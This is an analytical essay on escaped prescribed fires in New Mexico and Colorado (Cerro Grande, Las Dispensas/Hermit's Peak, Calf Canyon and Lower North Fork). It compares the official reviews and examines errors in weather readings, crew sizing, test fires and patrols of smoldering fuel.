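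Around noon, the wind strengthened, and people at the site estimated gusts of up to 50 miles an hour. The fire jumped the road into Frijoles Canyon, climbed into the treetops and threw embers eastward. By 5 p.m., a spot fire east of the unit covered about 100 acres. Crews contained the fires in the canyon, but not the one to the east.

A national-level team took command on May 8, and by May 9 the fire had burned about 3,700 acres. On May 10, the wind rose again, to more than 70 miles an hour according to the Associated Press, and grounded the aircraft. Embers landed a mile or more beyond the fire lines, and the fire entered Los Alamos.

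The evidence suggests that the escaped fire came from the response rather than from what the crew lit on May 4. Robertson found no sign that the escape began in the area burned on the first night. He concluded that burning near the road had supplied the flames and dried out the trees above them. Hill testified that the added fire on the west side "led directly" to the loss of control. The National Park Service board thought the west side was the most plausible origin, though witnesses disagreed. Gleason told Hill's team that lighting the west side had been a tactical error, and that he would not have done it with better information about the wind.

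It is less certain that the original fire would have gone out if crews had left the lower slopes unlit. Robertson thought the fire would probably have slowed or stopped in the damp timber, given enough people to hold the slopover. The crew had tried to light that timber overnight and failed. But the board found that the fire moved into the second-phase area, which was mostly timber, on the afternoon of May 5, before crews began burning out the lower slopes. It might have reached the road by itself, although probably more slowly and with less heat. The crews also had so few options because Powell had let the first burn run downhill and then lost the people who could have stopped it.

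The wind was more predictable than the board's list of main causes suggests. The list included "extreme wind events that were not anticipated or predicted," but the board also noted that forecasters had issued a red flag warning, an alert for dangerous fire weather, for high westerly winds on both May 6 and May 7. The strongest gust at the laboratory's weather station on May 7 was 35 miles an hour, less than the 37 recorded there on the evening of May 5. Conditions on the mountain may have been worse, but a plan for burning in New Mexico in May should have allowed for a windy afternoon.

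### Broken rules or missing rules

The investigations largely agree about the events but disagree about whether people broke the rules. The National Interagency Fire Center team concluded that the staff had failed to follow required policies. According to the Fire Investigation Team's *The Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire*, an independent board reviewed the team's work and accepted all of its findings except the criticism of the National Weather Service. Two months later, Hill found mostly "procedural gaps" and unclear policies. The Board of Inquiry found poor judgment but no violations of policy.

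| Issue | National Interagency Fire Center | Hill | National Park Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity rating | Staff did not follow the rating system | The Park Service's instructions were wrong | Staff followed the process but used the agency's faulty web page |
| Review of the plan | No one reviewed it substantively | Policy did not call for outside review | Seven planning meetings amounted to a substantive review |
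| Go/no-go checklist | Staff did not complete it | Policy did not require it | Staff discussed the items, and policy did not require a written record |
| Contingency crews | Staff did not order them or put them on standby before ignition | Agencies disagreed about when a burn could use them | Policy did not require standby, but Powell should have pursued the order |
| Fire lit after the declaration | It departed from the written strategy | Policy should have put public safety ahead of natural resources | It followed the written strategy but contributed to the escape |

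Much of the disagreement arose because the first investigation and the board applied different rules. The board argued that the first investigation had judged the staff partly by a 1995 federal policy, which the Secretaries of the Interior and Agriculture had adopted but the agencies had not fully written into their manuals. The board used only the Park Service rules in force on May 4, 2000. Someone could therefore fall short of the national policy without violating any rule the Park Service had given its staff.

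The first team had one week, and its report is inconsistent in places. For example, it finds that the late arrival of the Forest Service crew did not affect the escape, but concludes that enough extra crews on May 5 might have prevented the whole sequence. The board took five months, interviewed 26 witnesses, and traced the rating error to its source. The board's account and Hill's are more convincing on the rating and the checklist.

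But the board's job was to recommend whether the Park Service should discipline its employees, and five of its six members worked for the Park Service. Its finding of no violations also seems generous. Some shifts lasted 30 to 35 hours, and the board itself found that the crew had exceeded the guidelines, which recommend an hour of rest for every two of work. The prescription also allowed nine-foot flames, although the park's overall fire plan set the limit at eight feet. The board called this a "procedural inconsistency" and doubted that it had affected the outcome.

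If the board was right, the staff could follow nearly every rule and still burn down part of a town, so punishing them would not have fixed the problem. Hill recommended that agencies define contingency resources, require a documented checklist and have experts from outside the responsible agency review the plans for risky burns. The Forest Service at first questioned whether outside review was practical. *Lessons Learned From the Cerro Grande (Los Alamos) Fire and Actions Needed* (Hill, 2000) reports that both departments had agreed to the recommendations by August. The checklist is now mandatory, but the current federal standard only encourages outside review.

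## Las Dispensas, New Mexico, 2022: an approved plan and an escape within hours

Twenty-two years after Cerro Grande, Forest Service staff lit another prescribed burn in northern New Mexico, this time with a reviewed plan, a completed checklist and more people than the plan required. They lit the test fire at 11:34 a.m. on April 6, 2022, and about five hours later the district ranger declared a wildfire, later known as Hermit's Peak. On April 22 it merged with the Calf Canyon fire, which also began as a prescribed burn. By late June the combined fire covered more than 341,000 acres and was the largest in the state's recorded history, according to Wildfire Today's *Report released for the prescribed fire that led to the Hermits Peak*.

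The fullest account is the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022). Randy Moore, the agency's chief, gave an internal team 21 days to write it. The U.S. Forest Service (2022) also released the local ranger district's narrative and log, with names blacked out.

The district had a strong reason to burn. About 17,000 people in and around the city of Las Vegas, New Mexico, drink water from the Gallinas watershed. In 2000, a wildfire mostly in the next valley sent ash and sediment into the city's water treatment plant. Parts of the Gallinas watershed had 700 to 1,000 trees an acre, and a severe fire there could have done much more damage.

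Las Dispensas was a block of about 1,200 acres on the eastern edge of the project, beside private land. The staff decided to burn only Unit 10, which covered about 150 acres of the block. They thought that earlier burning had left light fuel there, that recent snow had dampened it, and that a northwest wind would push the fire away from private land.

### April 6 by the clock

The burn boss split the crew into a northern and a southern group, each with some people to light the fire and others to hold it. At 8:53 a.m., the National Weather Service issued a forecast for the site, with a minimum humidity of 9 to 13 percent and possible gusts of 25 miles an hour. The burn boss completed the go/no-go checklist, and the crew lit the test fire on a rocky knob at the northwest end of the unit. A few single trees burst into flame where heavy wood lay beneath them, but otherwise the fire crept through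 pine needles. At 12:34 p.m., the burn boss reported to the dispatch center that the test had succeeded. (In the district's log, the test began at 11:47 and succeeded at 12:20.)

The southern group began lighting at 1 p.m. The first spot fire appeared at 1:35 on the northern side, and the crew put it out immediately. At 1:51, the burn boss called the forest's deputy fire officer about getting extra crews for the next day.

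The northern fire then backed downhill into heavier fuel. One member of the lighting team, returning up the slope, laid a second strip of fire without telling anyone. The flames grew, groups of trees caught, and at 2:26 the crew found a 10-by-20-foot spot fire across the line. The northern group stopped lighting, people from the southern group came to help, and they contained the spot at a quarter of an acre.

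This was probably the last good chance to stop for the day. Instead, the burn boss and the leader of the northern lighting team agreed to bring the fire around a corner to flatter ground and leave it there for the night. The district's narrative describes this as creating a burned buffer at the corner, so the staff may have seen the extra lighting as a precaution. The reviewers still faulted them for continuing after clear signs that the fire was intense and the surrounding fuel was ready to burn.

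Lighting in the north stayed on hold for more than an hour. The lighting leader wanted to wait until the holding crew was ready, but he could not reach the holding boss by radio because some of the hotshots were talking on their own channel. A squad leader finally reached the holding boss on that channel, who replied that everything was good and there were no new spot fires. At 3:45, a trainee radioed the lighting leader that the team would resume, and three people carried fire down the slope. The lighting leader asked the trainee to hold them back, but they had already reached the bottom.

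At 3:55, the burn boss reported several spot fires, and all lighting stopped. By 4:06 there were about a dozen, and he asked for contingency crews. By 4:15, embers were starting fires faster than the crew could put them out, and the burn boss soon pulled everyone back to the vehicles. The contingency crews were at an annual training meeting in Taos, about 70 miles away according to Wildfire Today. At 4:30, the fire ran uphill through the treetops. The dispatcher passed on the burn boss's recommendation at 4:38, and the ranger declared a wildfire.

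The deputy fire officer had known about the meeting, because he had agreed to send more people for Friday, once the meeting was over. The first air tankers arrived at about 7 p.m. and the first crews from Taos at about 8, almost four hours after the request. By then most of the original crew had gone. The 20 hotshots left for Las Vegas at 5:55, although the burn boss had urged them to stay while the fire was spreading slowly. He recorded that their superintendent was uncomfortable with the plan of attack and that the crew was tired. The released papers do not include the superintendent's account.

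Closer contingency crews would have helped only if the burn boss had called them earlier. The Forest Service now requires extra people and equipment within 30 minutes for its most complex burns, according to the Office of Rep. Vasquez's *New Mexico lawmakers seek assurances amid prescribed burns*. Crews arriving 30 minutes after the 4:06 request would have reached Unit 10 six minutes after the fire ran into the treetops. If the burn boss had called them at 2:26, they would have arrived almost an hour before the group of spot fires that the crew could not contain. The district had rated this burn as moderately complex, so the requirement might not have applied to it.

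### The air was drier than the log showed

The prescription set a minimum humidity of 12 percent. A lookout on a nearby ridge measured the weather every hour with a Kestrel handheld electronic meter. The recorded humidity stayed well above the minimum until 4 p.m.

The lookout also wrote down two temperatures from which anyone can calculate humidity using a standard table. The dry-bulb temperature is the ordinary air temperature. The wet-bulb temperature is lower, because evaporation cools a wet thermometer, and the drier the air, the wider the gap. When the U.S. Forest Service reviewers did this calculation, some of the results were much lower than the humidity in the log:

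| Time | Dry bulb (°F) | Wet bulb (°F) | Humidity in the log | Recalculated humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 50 | 37 | 30% | 30% |
| Noon | 55 | 39 | 25% | 24% |
| 1 p.m. | 57 | 37 | 22% | 11% |
| 2 p.m. | 51 | 36 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 p.m. | 56 | 37 | 18% | 13% |
| 4 p.m. | 56 | 35 | 10% | 6% |

If the recalculated figures are right, the burn was outside its prescription at 1 p.m., when the southern group started lighting and 35 minutes before the first spot fire. A correct reading would have given the burn boss a reason to stop while there was still little fire on the ground.

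The recalculated humidity for 1 p.m. is uncertain, however. The reviewers assumed that the temperatures were right and the logged humidity was wrong, but the lookout could have misread a temperature. At that elevation, a wet-bulb reading of 40 degrees instead of 37 would give a humidity of about 23 percent, close to the logged figure. The recalculated humidity also halves between noon and 1 p.m. and then doubles by 2, which is a little odd. But observations by the leader of the southern lighting team fit the recalculated values better than the logged ones. The reviewers could not find the source of the error because nobody had recorded the dew point, a third measure of moisture that the plan required. They described the meter's readings as nearly 10 percent too high, but only the 1 p.m. reading was that far off.

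The plan also included a management action point that called for the crew to check the weather every half hour if humidity fell close to 12 percent or wind stayed near 8 miles an hour for 20 minutes. The crew kept taking readings hourly. But the logged humidity did not come close to 12 percent until 4 p.m., five minutes after all lighting had stopped. The crew missed the action point largely because of the humidity error. Acting on it would only have required more readings, presumably with the same meter.

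The burn boss could tell from the forecast alone that the air might become too dry, because most of the predicted humidity range of 9 to 13 percent was below the limit. In his defense, humidity is usually lowest in the afternoon, and the crew had planned to stop lighting if conditions left the prescription. But fuel that is already burning keeps burning after the lighting stops, so a crew that lights heavy debris at 2 p.m. also has to be able to contain it in the conditions at 4 p.m.

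News coverage, such as Source New Mexico's *Forecasts showed 25 mph gusts on the day U.S. Forest Service ignited*, also focused on the forecast gusts, which were exactly at the prescription's upper limit. The forecast therefore put both humidity and wind at or past the dangerous end of their prescribed ranges on the same afternoon, a combination the federal standard warns about. The lookout recorded no gusts above 15 miles an hour, and the wind's direction caused more trouble than its speed. The staff had counted on a northwest wind to push the fire into the unit, but for much of the day it blew up the slopes and canyons from the south and east. Staff told the reviewers that forecasts for the area were seldom right about the wind on the ground, because the terrain steers it, yet they chose the unit partly on the basis of a wind forecast.

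### Recent snow and a long drought

The staff had looked for signs of dryness and found some reassurance. On April 3, three days before the burn, they sampled dead wood in another part of Las Dispensas. Small branches had a moisture content of 11 percent and logs 16 percent, which the district read as "well within prescription". Snow had fallen that weekend, and the ignition authorization cited it as offsetting the long drought. (The ranger had signed the form on March 24, so either someone added the note later or it referred to earlier snow.)

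The same samples showed that the average moisture of living conifer needles fell from 113 percent of their dry weight to 94 percent between March 16 and April 3. Drier needles make it easier for a fire on the ground to climb into the trees. The plan called for sampling the needles, but the prescription set no moisture limit for them, so there was no reading at which staff had to call off the burn.

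The usual instruments for tracking a dry season provided little useful data. One of the two nearby automatic weather stations was out of service because nobody had maintained it. The other was on the far side of a high ridge, in a different local climate, and had been offline for several weeks that winter. The plan also required staff to monitor the energy release component, an index of how much heat the available fuel could give off, but set no level at which they should be concerned. According to Wildfire Today, the index was 37 that day, compared with an average of 23 for the date and a record of 41.

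### The test fire and the piled debris

The plan, which the district wrote on the NWCG template, required a test fire in a place that was easy to control and "representative of the entire burn unit". The crew chose the knob because it had little heavy fuel and they could put the fire out quickly if they disliked the result. Staff later described the spot as "scabby" and recalled that the fire took some time to get going. The reviewers concluded that the knob did not represent the unit.

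Contractors had left cut wood below the knob when they prepared the control lines in the summer of 2021. They cut small trees and low branches, dragged them at least 66 feet into the unit, and left them up to two feet deep. This was meant to make the line easier to hold by keeping heavy fuel away from it. The work met the terms of the contract, but it left bands of dead wood parallel to the line, some of them under trees with low branches. According to the U.S. Forest Service narrative, the band near the test site was closer, about 33 feet from the line.

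The problem was worst at the northern end of Unit 10, where the unit narrows into a dogleg. The boundaries there are close together, so the debris from both lines ended up in a small space and embers had only a short distance to travel to leave the unit. The district had chosen Unit 10 partly because it had burned before, but the northern part had no record of earlier fire. The trees that caught after 2 p.m. stood over the debris, and their embers started the spot fires.

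The test fire still gave a useful warning. Even on the knob, trees had caught wherever heavy wood lay beneath them, and the crew knew there was much more heavy wood down the slope. The day before, the northern lighting leader had discussed with four hotshots whether the debris might be too dense, and had asked them to look at two other units that could be burned instead. A test in the debris would have been riskier, but the crew would have seen how the trees above it reacted before committing to the rest of the unit.

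### Too few people to catch an escape

Planners described the vegetation at Las Dispensas using four fuel models, which are standard categories that a computer program uses to predict how fast and how intensely a fire will burn. All four covered forest litter or logging debris. In the fastest of these, the program predicted that fire would spread 22.8 chains (about 1,500 feet) an hour. The plan called for enough people to build fireline faster than that.

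The mistake was to compare the crew's speed with the speed of the fire's front. The crew also has to build line along both sides of an escaped fire while the front keeps moving, which doubles the required speed from 22.8 to 45.6 chains an hour. The program's CONTAIN module, which simulates a crew building line around a spreading fire, puts the minimum slightly higher, at 48 chains (about 3,170 feet) an hour under the most optimistic assumptions. The plan called for less than half the line-building speed needed to contain an escape.

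The plan required at least 18 people, and 31 came. A state inmate crew of 14 had canceled shortly before the burn, but the burn boss and the deputy fire officer decided to go ahead because 31 was "almost double the required numbers". If the minimum had grown in proportion to the line-building speed, it would have been 18 × 48 / 22.8, or about 38. By that rough measure, the burn was about seven people short, and the canceled crew would have made up the difference.

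The shortage was probably larger in practice. The 31 included the burn boss, a prevention officer and the people lighting the fire. The plan also relied on engine crews, but engines could not reach most of Unit 10, so those crews worked on foot with hand tools. A small off-road vehicle with a water tank was used in place of the engines, and it was running out of water as the spot fires multiplied.

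The predicted spread rate was also too low, because none of the plan's four fuel models covered the grass that had grown since thinning opened up the forest in 2008. At the prescription's highest wind speed, the reviewers' charts show fire spreading at about 114 chains an hour in open forest with grass, compared with about 20 for the fuel model with the fastest spread in the plan. The grass model also predicts flames about 11 feet long, instead of just under 8, and the model that best matched the piled debris predicts about 12. The winds on April 6 were lighter, so these are not estimates of what the crew faced. But even with the arithmetic corrected, a plan that kept the old fuel description would still have called for too small a crew.

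### How the errors got through

The burn plan, finished in December 2019, covered many units in the watershed, so a single description of the fuel had to represent thousands of acres. A technical reviewer recommended the plan six days after it was finished, without asking for any changes, and the ranger approved it in January 2020.

The complexity rating should have revealed some of the problems. The planner at first rated three items as high risk and then lowered all of them to moderate:

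- For safety, the planner's reasoning was that only 18 people were needed, and the document cited CONTAIN runs as support. The reviewers found that nobody had done any.
- For the difficulty of controlling an escape, the planner relied on crews to clear concentrations of fuel from the control lines. When contractors did that work in 2021, they created new concentrations inside the unit.
- For logistics, the planner listed no new precautions at all.

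The document also contradicted itself, putting the chance of embers igniting fuel outside the unit at low in one part and moderate to high in another. On the afternoon of April 6, the lookout estimated it at 70 percent. The reviewers concluded that the rating had given the ranger the impression that "risks had been reduced, when in fact that was not the case". A high rating would have required a Type 1 burn boss, but the reviewers did not argue that a different burn boss would have acted differently. The burn boss in charge was fully qualified and had run at least 12 burns at his grade since 2015.

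The ranger approved the plan and its rating again in October 2021. By then the contractors had left their debris, and summer rain had produced a late growth of grass that dried out in the fall. New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, said it was hard to understand how officials could repeatedly re-approve a plan without adjusting it for the drought, according to her office's *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review* (2022). Her criticism seems fair but is incomplete. Drought was at least on the list of topics the ranger and burn boss were supposed to discuss before ignition. The new debris was harder to catch, because someone had to walk the unit with the 2019 fuel description and notice that it no longer matched.

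### Pressure to catch up

The district was behind on its burning. A government shutdown had interrupted work in the winter of 2018–19, a court order protecting the Mexican spotted owl restricted burning from September 2019 to October 2020, and the pandemic had sent most employees home in March 2020. Las Dispensas was the district's priority burn for the year. The staff had hoped to light it in the fall of 2021, but the weather was too dry and windy. In March 2022 they put it off again because of wind, snow and wet roads.

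National targets were rising. The Forest Service had burned an average of 1.4 million acres a year over about a dozen years, and its reviewers estimated that it would need to burn 2.5 to 4 million a year to meet the goals of a 2021 infrastructure law. They wrote that pressure from the forest, the district and the burn boss to catch up had created "unrealistic expectations". On April 6 a hotshot crew was available, smoke would disperse well, and the staff expected conditions to stay within the prescription. The reviewers thought that the expectations and this narrow window had together led people to accept risks they had not foreseen.

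On several occasions, both before ignition and after the test fire, some of the staff felt that the dry conditions would make the burn difficult and riskier, but they accepted the assignment. Apart from the conversation about the debris on April 5, the reviewers did not record who had these doubts or whether they told the burn boss. Whether they told the burn boss matters, because overruling an objection is a different problem from never hearing it. The reviewers suggested requiring the leaders of the lighting and holding teams to record in writing whether they agree with the test result or the decision to go ahead.

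It is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. The reviewers wrote only that it "may have led to taking greater risk", and Andrew Hay, reporting for Reuters, kept the same qualification. The district had canceled this burn several times and had cut it from about 1,200 acres to 150, which suggests its staff did not feel they had to burn whatever the risk. But each cancellation made the next acceptable day more valuable. A forecast that straddled the humidity limit may have looked better in April, after months of postponements, than it would have in the fall.

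### The district's earlier escape

The same ranger district had lost control of a burn in the same watershed less than five years earlier. In the fall of 2017, crews burned piles of logging debris without digging control lines around them, because they expected snow to stop the fire from spreading. The snow was thin and melted quickly, and fire crept away from the piles for weeks. In January 2018 the district declared part of it a wildfire, mainly because ash could have washed into the city's water. The fire had stayed well inside the project area, so the consequences were minor.

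The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) reads much like the later review. It concluded that the plan was current and followed policy, the weather on the days of ignition was within the prescription, and the staff were qualified. The problem was that firefighters expected burning on snow to work as it had in years with normal snowfall, although a dry La Niña winter was setting in. They also had a warning from another pile burn in the watershed, which had become hard to control once its snow melted and had started small fires on private land.

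A companion study, the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire FLA* (2018), drew on conversations with the people involved, who disagreed about whether the burn had needed control lines. When the district asked for extra people, the crews it contacted thought they could choose whether to come. The forest's headquarters had little or no part in planning the project. The study recommended face-to-face conversations about risk between burn bosses and the officials above them, and better ways for employees to give feedback.

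The district seems to have learned the most specific lesson. Its 2019 plan allowed pile burning only with control lines around the whole unit, unless there was a separate plan and continuous snow cover. The broader mistake, trusting a little snow in a dry year, recurred in 2022, when the ignition authorization relied on snow to offset the drought. This parallel is an inference that the 2022 reviewers did not draw. They repeated the 2018 recommendations on feedback and face-to-face conversations almost word for word, citing the earlier study, so they evidently thought the advice still needed following.

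### Whether the staff followed the plan

In his foreword to the 2022 review, Moore wrote that the employees had "followed all procedures and policies". The reviewers concluded more narrowly that the crew had followed the approved plan. Wildfire Today was more cautious again, writing that the crew had generally followed it for most but not all of the parameters. The evidence in the review fits the cautious version best:

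| What the plan required | What happened |
|---|---|
| A test fire in a place representative of the whole unit | The crew lit it on a rocky knob with light fuel |
| Humidity of at least 12 percent | By recalculation, it was 11 percent at 1 p.m. and 6 percent at 4 p.m. |
| Weather readings every half hour once humidity came close to 12 percent | The lookout kept taking them every hour |
| Dew point in the hourly weather readings | Nobody recorded it |
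| A sign-in sheet covering everyone on the burn | Some people were missing from the briefing record |

The last two are paperwork problems, although a dew point would have helped expose the humidity error. The test fire is more serious, because the crew could see that the knob differed from the slope below it. The humidity breach is also serious, but the crew apparently did not know about it until 4 p.m. They believed they were within the prescription, and the reviewers seem to have based their favorable conclusion largely on that belief.

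The reviewers assessed the written plan separately, in a table of its parts. They marked every required part in the table as consistent with policy, but also named six of those parts as contributing factors in the escape: the complexity rating, the description of the area, the prescription, the crew and equipment, the holding plan and the contingency plan. The table omits monitoring, the part that required the dew point. The reviewers marked the test fire as consistent with policy and not a contributing factor, presumably because the written instruction was sound and only the crew's choice of site was wrong.

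The plan could meet policy and still be wrong because the policy mostly required the planner to fill in each part and have qualified people sign it. It did not require anyone to run CONTAIN or to map the fuel with newer software. The three signatures, in 2019, 2020 and 2021, were valid, but the fuel description was still inaccurate.

Following the plan more strictly might have prevented this escape. A burn boss who treated the 12 percent humidity limit as absolute would probably have canceled after reading the forecast. But that would have been partly luck, because the planner had chosen the limit using predictions that left out the grass and the piled debris. On a day with 15 percent humidity, the same crew could have followed the plan completely and still had too few people to catch an escape.

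The review team worked for the Forest Service, whose burn had escaped, and the governor complained that nobody appeared to have been held to account. Even so, the team published the evidence against its own favorable summary, including the missing calculation and the unrepresentative test. Forest Service policy already required an annual review of each burn plan. The team asked the agency to define "review" and to say whether it included inspecting the fuel in person.

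## Calf Canyon and Lower North Fork: fires that revived after ignition had ended

The crew at Las Dispensas lost control of its fire within hours of lighting it. The Calf Canyon fire, which later merged with that one, came from piles of cut wood that the same ranger district had finished lighting in January 2022. Ten years earlier, the Lower North Fork burn in Colorado had escaped on its fifth day, about an hour after the crew packed up its hoses.

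### Piles burned on snow

After a burn escaped in 2018, the district required a separate plan for burning piles on snow without control lines. The U.S. Forest Service's *District Wide Pile Burn Plan* (2021) appears to be that plan. The planner rated the work as low complexity and required a crew of three. The prescription had two conditions: continuous snow over the entire unit, and smoke that dispersed well enough to meet state rules. It set no minimum snow depth and no limit on fuel moisture.

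The planner relied on snow rather than a holding crew to contain the fire, writing that "because of required snow, holding will not be an issue." The snow therefore had to last longer than the fire. The technical reviewer noticed this and suggested that the plan say the snow must persist while the piles smoldered, and the final plan has similar wording. But the planner expected a project to last "several days", and the piles smoldered for more than two months.

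The plan required qualified firefighters to patrol until someone declared the fire out, but it let the burn boss decide how often. It called for "visual monitoring" of the piles and did not require anyone to measure their heat.

Crews were on their second day of lighting on January 11, according to InciWeb's *Gallinas Canyon WUI Prescribed Pile Burn* (2022). Two weeks later they had treated 266 of the 374 acres and reported "full consumption" of the piles there, according to NM Fire Info's *SFNF Continues Gallinas WUI Prescribed Pile Burn* (2022). The pile that revived may have been in the 108 acres they had not yet burned. In any case, consumption measures how much wood is gone, and a pile can lose nearly all its wood and still have hot charcoal underneath.

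The burn ended on January 29. Investigators concluded that fire stayed dormant below the surface through three snowfalls, according to NM Fire Info's *Fire Investigators Determine Cause of Calf Canyon Fire* (2022). The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* (2022), the official summary of the agency's review, adds that crews had lit the piles "under varying amounts of snow cover." Thin snow cover would have met the prescription if it was unbroken, but not if it was patchy.

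### A small fire inside a line

On the night of April 8, an aircraft with infrared sensors was mapping the Hermits Peak fire, which the district had started two days earlier. It detected two small heat sources, each about four miles from the main fire, according to mapping records that Wildfire Today found. One never appeared on a later flight, so either it went out or firefighters put it out. The other was at the burned piles. The aircraft was presumably there only because the Las Dispensas burn had escaped.

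The next day someone reported smoke, and crews built a line around 1.5 acres. Over the next couple of days they checked that there was no heat or flame near the edge. The aircraft still recorded heat at the site early on April 10. The fire crossed the line on April 19, and three days later strong wind drove it into the Hermits Peak fire. It had probably been burning inside the line the whole time, although the national forest's statement, quoted by Wildfire Today, described it as having "reignited" on April 19.

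The combined fire burned 341,735 acres, according to InciWeb's *Calf Canyon Fire Update August 21, 2022* (2022), and destroyed 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* (2022). The Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Governor Lujan Grisham statement on cause of Calf Canyon Fire* (2022) reported hundreds of homes lost and tens of thousands of people displaced. Fighting the fire had cost more than $132 million by late May, according to FOX Weather's *Largest fire in New Mexico history caused by planned burns*. Flash floods later caused further damage in the burned area. These totals cover both fires and can't be reliably divided between them.

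### Lower North Fork, Colorado, March 2012

The Lower North Fork burn is better documented. *Lower North Fork Prescribed Fire* (Colorado Department of Natural Resources, 2012) is the report of an independent team convened by the governor of Colorado and the president of Colorado State University. The Colorado State Forest Service had planned the burn on land belonging to Denver's water utility, south of Conifer. At least six years before the burn, machines had shredded small trees and brush on the gentler slopes of the 50-acre unit, leaving a layer of wood chips and many dry stumps.

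Ignition on Thursday, March 22, went well. The weather stayed within the prescription except for occasional gusts, the crew was larger than the plan required, and the flames were mostly under three feet. On Friday the crew used more than 6,000 gallons of water to put out everything within about 200 feet of the edge. They stayed out of the interior because fire-weakened trees were falling there, and because letting it burn itself out is normal practice and removes more fuel.

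Over the next three days, the forecast got worse while the number of people at the burn fell:

| Day | People at the burn | Forecast for Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, March 23 | 34, with five engines | No mention of strong wind in the site forecast |
| Saturday, March 24 | 1 | "Fairly strong" wind in the morning forecast, then a fire weather watch |
| Sunday, March 25 | 0 | Red flag warning, with gusts of up to 50 mph |
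| Monday, March 26 | 3, with a pickup and a small utility vehicle | Gusts of up to 60 mph |

The man who patrolled on Saturday saw two smokes, both well inside the unit, and no heat near the edge. On his way home he took down the main highway signs about the burn so that anyone who saw smoke would call 911. He, the burn boss and the district forester then agreed that nobody needed to patrol on Sunday, although the plan required at least three days of patrol after ignition and Sunday was the third.

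The same man returned on Monday morning with two firefighters. The two smokes were still there. They found nothing wrong at the edge, so they took apart the pump and hoses and had them packed by about 12:30 p.m. They had left their engine at the station, partly because a pickup was handier for hauling the equipment. Because of the warning, they also expected other agencies to call for help with wildfires that day and wanted to be ready, which gave them a reason to finish at the burn quickly.

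Minutes later the clouds cleared and the wind rose. Embers blew along the ground "like fleas" and relit material in the strip that had looked cold since Thursday. At 1 p.m. a firefighter asked for the engine but said they did not need more people. They caught two desk-sized spot fires. Then the patrol leader found a third, about ten feet square, in a dip in the ridge where a spot fire had also started during preparatory burning the previous October. By 1:50 it covered 1.5 acres, about 650 times its area when he found it. At 2:30, when it had reached seven acres, he declared an escape.

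The Lower North Fork fire burned 4,140 acres and killed three residents at their homes, as Wildfire Today reported in *Another report about Lower North Fork Fire offers recommendations*. It destroyed or damaged 27 homes and caused $11.3 million in property damage, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* (2013).

### What the Colorado reviewers concluded

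The reviewers treated the wind as the immediate cause, acting on heat and unburned fuel left inside the unit. They found that leaving the burn unstaffed on Sunday broke the plan, but rated the effect on the outcome as "neutral". The crew had already met the 200-foot standard, and the reviewers could only speculate about whether a patrol would have put out anything more. They called the response to the red flag warning a "missed opportunity" but found that it complied with the plan. They thought leaving the engine behind and packing up the hoses raised the risk only slightly, because three people could not have controlled so large an area in that wind even with more water.

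The neutral rating is defensible, but it reflects badly on the patrols, because a Sunday patrol following the usual practice would have walked the edge, seen the same two smokes and gone home. The reviewers mostly compared the crew's choices with what the same three people could have done with slightly better equipment. They did not estimate what Friday's 34 people and five engines could have done. If someone had been posted at the dip in the ridge, the third spot fire might have been as easy to catch as the first two.

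The plan already required crews, if forecasters predicted high winds, to concentrate on the downwind edge and stay until they had mopped up to 200 feet "and/or" the wind had passed. Because of the "or", the crew did not have to be there on Monday once it had finished the 200-foot strip on Friday. The plan's optional guidelines for severe drought paired the strip with four further days of daily patrols. Drought readings were too low to trigger these guidelines, so the crew did more than they required by mopping up the full 200 feet. But it did not add the patrols, which would have covered both Sunday and Monday.

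Fire crews across the country use the 200-foot standard, which is adequate in most weather but was a poor fit here. If the unit had been square, a 200-foot strip around its inside edge would have left about 27 of the 50 acres untouched. The planner's modeling also predicted that embers from burning treetops could travel more than 300 feet in winds above 15 miles an hour. However, no available model covered embers that blew along the ground, and none of the witnesses had seen that before.

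### Why a quiet fire can still be dangerous

A fire may keep smoldering, or burning slowly, after its flames go out. Smoldering needs less air than flaming, and a covering of ash or soil holds in the heat. According to the Colorado reviewers, fire in the roots of dry stumps can last for days and possibly weeks. Charcoal in a pile can smolder longer. In February 2022, another district of the same national forest burned piles that later caused the Cerro Pelado fire. That fire covered more than 60 square miles and came within a few miles of Los Alamos, the Associated Press reported in *US Forest Service burn started wildfire that nearly reached Los Alamos* (2023). According to the Durango Herald, an investigator dug into one of the piles by hand on April 29 and found about ten shovelfuls of smoldering charcoal, which burst into flame in the wind.

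While the heat persists, the fuel around it can become more dangerous. At Lower North Fork, the shaded ravines at the bottom of the unit had been too damp to burn properly on Thursday, and one of the burn's objectives was to leave some patches unburned for the health of the forest. Over the following days, the air and the leftover fuel grew warmer and much drier. The amount of smoke indicates how actively a fire is burning now, but the danger also depends on how much heat and fuel remain and what the wind will do next. The danger can therefore increase while the smoke stays the same or even diminishes.

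Late escapes are not unusual. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center listed 11 escapes in 2012 for which the start and escape dates are both known. Seven of them came three or more days after the burn began, though some of those crews may have lit more fire in between. The *Simms FLA, Fire Environment Analysis, and Declared Wildfire Review* (2023) describes a similar sequence in Colorado in May 2022, when crews mopped up and patrolled for three days, with less smoke each day, before a forecast cold front arrived.

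The heat at Calf Canyon was hidden, and better sensors might have found it in February. At Lower North Fork, however, the patrol saw smoke on both Saturday and Monday, although Wildfire Today's early report said that the crew had seen none. The patrol discounted the smoke because it was far from the edge of the burn, so the crew mainly needed a different rule about what to do with heat in the interior.

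### When quiet would be strong evidence

Seeing no smoke is good evidence that a fire is out only if an observer would probably have seen smoke from a fire that was still burning. Suppose that one burned pile in five still holds heat. Someone looking across the snow would notice one hot pile in ten, while someone with a thermal device would find 19 in 20. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the method, and on how many piles there are:

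| Check that found nothing | Chance that a given pile is still hot | Chance that at least one of 300 is |
|---|---|---|
| One look across the snow | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| One thermal check | 1.2% | 98% |
| Two independent thermal checks | 0.06% | 17% |
| Three independent thermal checks | 0.003% | 1% |

Looking across the snow barely changes the original estimate of 20 percent. A thermal check of one pile is strong evidence about that pile but weak evidence about the whole unit, because one missed pile is enough to start a wildfire. Repeating a check helps only if the result could differ each time. A crew that visits piles under the same snow ten times may miss the same heat every time because the snow hides it.

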